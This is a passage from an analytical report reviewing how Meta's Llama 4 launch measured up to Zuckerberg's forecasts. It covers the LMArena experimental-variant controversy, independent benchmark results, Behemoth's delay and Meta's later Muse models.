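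Huang's report came out on the Friday, according to the Reuters story *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4* (Jaiswal, 2025). The models came out the next day. The newsletter Interconnects, in a review titled *Llama 4*, called a Saturday launch "utterly bizarre" for such a prominent product. Most people had expected Llama 4 at LlamaCon, Meta's developer conference on 29 April, and a change to Meta's public code suggested that the company had planned to launch on Monday 7 April.

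These postponements suggest that Zuckerberg expected the models sooner than they arrived, and that his vague wording helped him. They don't make his forecast wrong, because he never announced the internal dates, but another two months of delay would have made it wrong under any interpretation.

### The LMArena score

LMArena is a public site where a user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their matchups, and one with a 10-point lead should win about 51%.

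In its launch post, Meta advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which put it in second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The qualification was easy to miss. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) first reported the ranking as Maverick's own, then added a correction saying that the ranked model wasn't the one Meta had released.

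Other testers noticed that the Maverick they could download behaved quite differently from the experimental version on LMArena. The site responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the matchups, with the prompts, answers and votes. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. It dropped from second place to fifth under an LMArena setting that adjusts for length and formatting. Part of its appeal was therefore presentation, though fifth would still have been a good result.

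In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, LMArena said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that the company should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena promised to tighten its policies and to test the released version of Maverick, which ranked 32nd by 12 April. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it, most of which had been out for some time.

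The drop to 32nd was less serious than it looks. The Decoder pointed out that the score differences between models were often marginal and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the ranking was a poor guide to ability.

Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* makes a stronger accusation in its headline than in the article itself. LMArena had not specifically forbidden customized models, and Meta had labeled this one "Experimental" on the site. But Meta's use of the score was misleading, even if every word was accurate. Meta did not tell readers that the score didn't apply to the model they could download. It also used the score to support a claim about Maverick's performance for its cost, which combined the quality of one model with the price of another.

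*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which used data from two million LMArena matchups, found that the site let a few companies test model variants privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested as many as 27 variants in one month before the Llama 4 release.

Choosing the best of many attempts raises a score even if the attempts are equally good. If a company tests 27 equally good variants and chance moves each score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing is genuine, and testing 27 of them doesn't prove that 1417 was a lucky score.

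Private testing also gives a company users' prompts and votes, which it can train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The researchers acknowledge that several of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena. They also name Google, OpenAI and Amazon as companies that benefited from private testing, so Meta was an extreme case of a wider practice.

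### Independent tests

Other tests of the released models had mixed results. Meta had claimed that Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks and roughly matched DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, on reasoning and coding.

| Test | What it measures | Maverick | Scout | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined score on seven tests | 49, later 50 | 36, later 43 | DeepSeek V3 53, GPT-4o 50 |
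| Fiction.live, at 120,000 tokens | Understanding of long stories | 28.1% | 15.6% | Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6% |
| Aider Polyglot | Programming exercises in six languages | 16% | not listed | 32% for an OpenAI model released nine days later |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 67% | not listed | 51% for a Llama 3.1 model, probably the 405B |

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, got results fairly close to Meta's claims. Maverick was about level with GPT-4o and a few points behind DeepSeek V3, which uses more than twice as many active parameters. Artificial Analysis later raised Scout's score by seven points and Maverick's by one, after it began to accept multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". A seven-point change from answer formatting is a good reason not to read much into small gaps on the company's index.

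Maverick did much worse on Aider Polyglot, scoring 16% according to Epoch AI's benchmark page *Llama 4 Maverick*. In that test, a model writes code for hard exercises and gets a second try after seeing which automated checks failed. The score is hard to reconcile with Meta's claim that Maverick outperformed GPT-4o-class models on coding.

The long-context results were the most embarrassing. Meta advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens, compared with 128,000 for Llama 3. Fiction.live's test uses layered stories in which a model must track changes over time and separate what a character knows from what the reader knows. With stories of 120,000 tokens, about 1% of its advertised limit, Scout answered fewer than one question in six correctly. Maverick did no better than the older Llama 3.3 70B.

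Meta's own evidence that Scout could handle 10 million tokens was weaker. It had trained Scout on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, then tested whether the model could find a planted fact in a long text, which a model can do without following a plot, and how well it predicted long stretches of code. Few people could try the full length at launch, because the hosting companies that Willison checked capped Scout at 128,000 or 328,000 tokens.

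Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven results on early deployments. He said Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready, and outside services would need several days to configure them properly. Willison's test of Scout gives this explanation some support. When he asked the model to summarize a long online discussion, one service returned pages of looping nonsense, while another gave a short but sensible answer. But a faulty deployment can't explain why Meta submitted a different model to LMArena, and Epoch AI still lists Maverick's coding score as 16%.

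Al-Dahle also denied a rumor that Meta had trained the models on test questions, saying "we would never do that", and none of the results above contradicts him. Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, later made a different accusation. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. That fits the LMArena episode and doesn't imply training on test questions. LeCun said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving after disagreements over the company's direction, so his account is neither first-hand nor neutral. It is more credible, though, because he was a senior insider admitting something that hurt his own employer.

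Reviewers also found strengths in the models. Interconnects called the released Maverick "quite smart" and its benchmark scores solid, and found its tone more reasonable than that of the chatty LMArena version. The Decoder reported that both models were cheap to use. Maverick's median price was $0.24 per million input tokens and $0.77 per million output tokens, while GPT-4o cost up to ten times as much. Much of the disappointment came from hobbyists and academics, who had relied on small Llama models they could run themselves. Even Scout, with 109 billion parameters, was too big for a consumer graphics card.

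### Modalities, reasoning and speed

Zuckerberg's October promises about the smaller models came out better than the launch did.

Zuckerberg's forecast of "new modalities" was half right. Scout and Maverick accept images as well as text, but so did two of the Llama 3.2 models that Meta had released in September 2024, a month before he spoke. The change was that Meta trained Llama 4 on text, images and video together from the start. On release day, Interconnects praised its image performance. Speech would have been a new modality, and in January Zuckerberg had called Llama 4 an "omni-model", which usually implies sound, but neither released model takes speech as input.

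Zuckerberg was right that Llama 4 would reason better, compared with Llama 3. Besides its gain on GPQA Diamond, Maverick scored 73% on the hardest problems in a competition-math benchmark, according to Epoch AI, against 50% for Llama 3.1 405B. Maverick also used about a twenty-fifth as much compute per token. But by early 2025 "reasoning model" had come to mean one that works through a problem at length before answering, and Meta had none ready at launch, though it had announced on a web page that one was coming soon.

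"Much faster" was very probably right too. A chip must read all of a model's active parameters from memory to produce each token, so a model with fewer active parameters can usually generate text faster. In one test that Willison quoted, Scout produced about 47 tokens per second on a Mac with Apple's M3 Ultra chip, with its parameters compressed to four bits each. That chip can read roughly 800 gigabytes per second, so at the same compression it could produce at most about 23 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and about four with the 405B if it had enough memory.

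His remaining promise, "capabilities", is too vague to score. The most striking new capability Meta advertised was the 10-million-token limit, but the Fiction.live results suggest it was of little practical use.

### Behemoth

When Meta previewed Behemoth on 5 April, it said the model beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several math and science benchmarks. These were interim scores, because Meta hadn't finished training the model. Meta also left out the strongest competitor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had already released and which, according to Interconnects, outclassed Behemoth.

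In mid-May the Wall Street Journal reported that Behemoth was late. According to Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away*, Meta had planned to release it at LlamaCon in April, then moved the release to June and later to "fall or later", because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, noted that Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

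By July Meta had finished training Behemoth and was considering dropping it. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, a reprint of a TechCrunch story, cites a New York Times report that Meta had held the model back because of poor internal results. Testing reportedly stopped when Meta set up a new AI lab that summer. The lab's leaders had discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model, one that outsiders can't download, according to *Meta's superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025), which summarizes the same report.

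These were discussions, and Zuckerberg still had to approve any change. A Meta spokesperson said the company would keep releasing leading open models, but hadn't released everything it had developed in the past. Meta never released Behemoth.

### The aim of leading the industry

Zuckerberg repeated his July aim on the January call, saying "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead". Llama 4 missed that goal by a wide margin. At release, Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. That was respectable for such a cheap model, but Meta had nothing stronger to offer. Even the version customized for LMArena only reached second place there.

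Llama 4 didn't clearly lead even among open models, since DeepSeek V3 scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index. Meta did not recover later in 2025. *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (Goldman, 2026) described the company as racing to catch up after falling behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that year.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs and Muse

Zuckerberg reorganized Meta's AI work within months of the launch. In June 2025 the company hired Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, as part of a $14 billion deal. Wang became Meta's chief AI officer and a leader of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun said that Zuckerberg had "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" in Llama 4 and had sidelined the whole generative AI group.

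The new lab's first model was Muse Spark, which Meta released on 8 April 2026, a year and three days after Scout and Maverick. It accepted speech as well as text and images. It was also closed, a possibility that Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) had reported. The newsletter article *Life After Llama* reported that it ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, much higher than Llama 4 had.

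Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026 and claimed to have caught up with the best models (Bell, 2026, *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier with its latest Wonder*). Three days later it returned to open weights with a version of Muse Spark that has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*).

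### Was Llama 4 short of compute?

Meta's account of Muse Spark suggests that Llama 4's training methods were a bigger problem than its compute. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it could now match Maverick's capabilities with "over an order of magnitude less compute". Maverick took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the new methods should need less than 2.2 × 10²³. A tenfold gain from better methods is worth roughly as much as the tenfold increase in compute that Zuckerberg forecast.

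To arrive at this claim, Meta trained a series of small models with the new methods, fitted a curve relating compute to performance, and used it to estimate how much compute the methods would need to reach Maverick's level. The claim doesn't mean that Meta trained Muse Spark with a tenth of Maverick's compute. Meta hasn't disclosed how much compute Muse Spark used, and it may well have been more than Maverick used. The gain might be smaller for very large models. Meta also didn't say whether it counted any of the compute for Behemoth, which served as Maverick's teacher. The new lab also had an interest in making its predecessor look inefficient.

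DeepSeek V3 provides a check that doesn't depend on Meta's claims. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which with 37 billion active parameters comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is one and a half times Maverick's compute and less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's. The version that outscored Maverick came out in March 2025, so a better open model was possible that spring with far less compute than Meta had.

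It's harder to say whether more compute would have made Behemoth good enough to release. A training run of the size Zuckerberg forecast would probably have produced a stronger model, even with Llama 4's methods. But Behemoth used about sixteen times as much compute as DeepSeek V3, and Meta still didn't think it was good enough.
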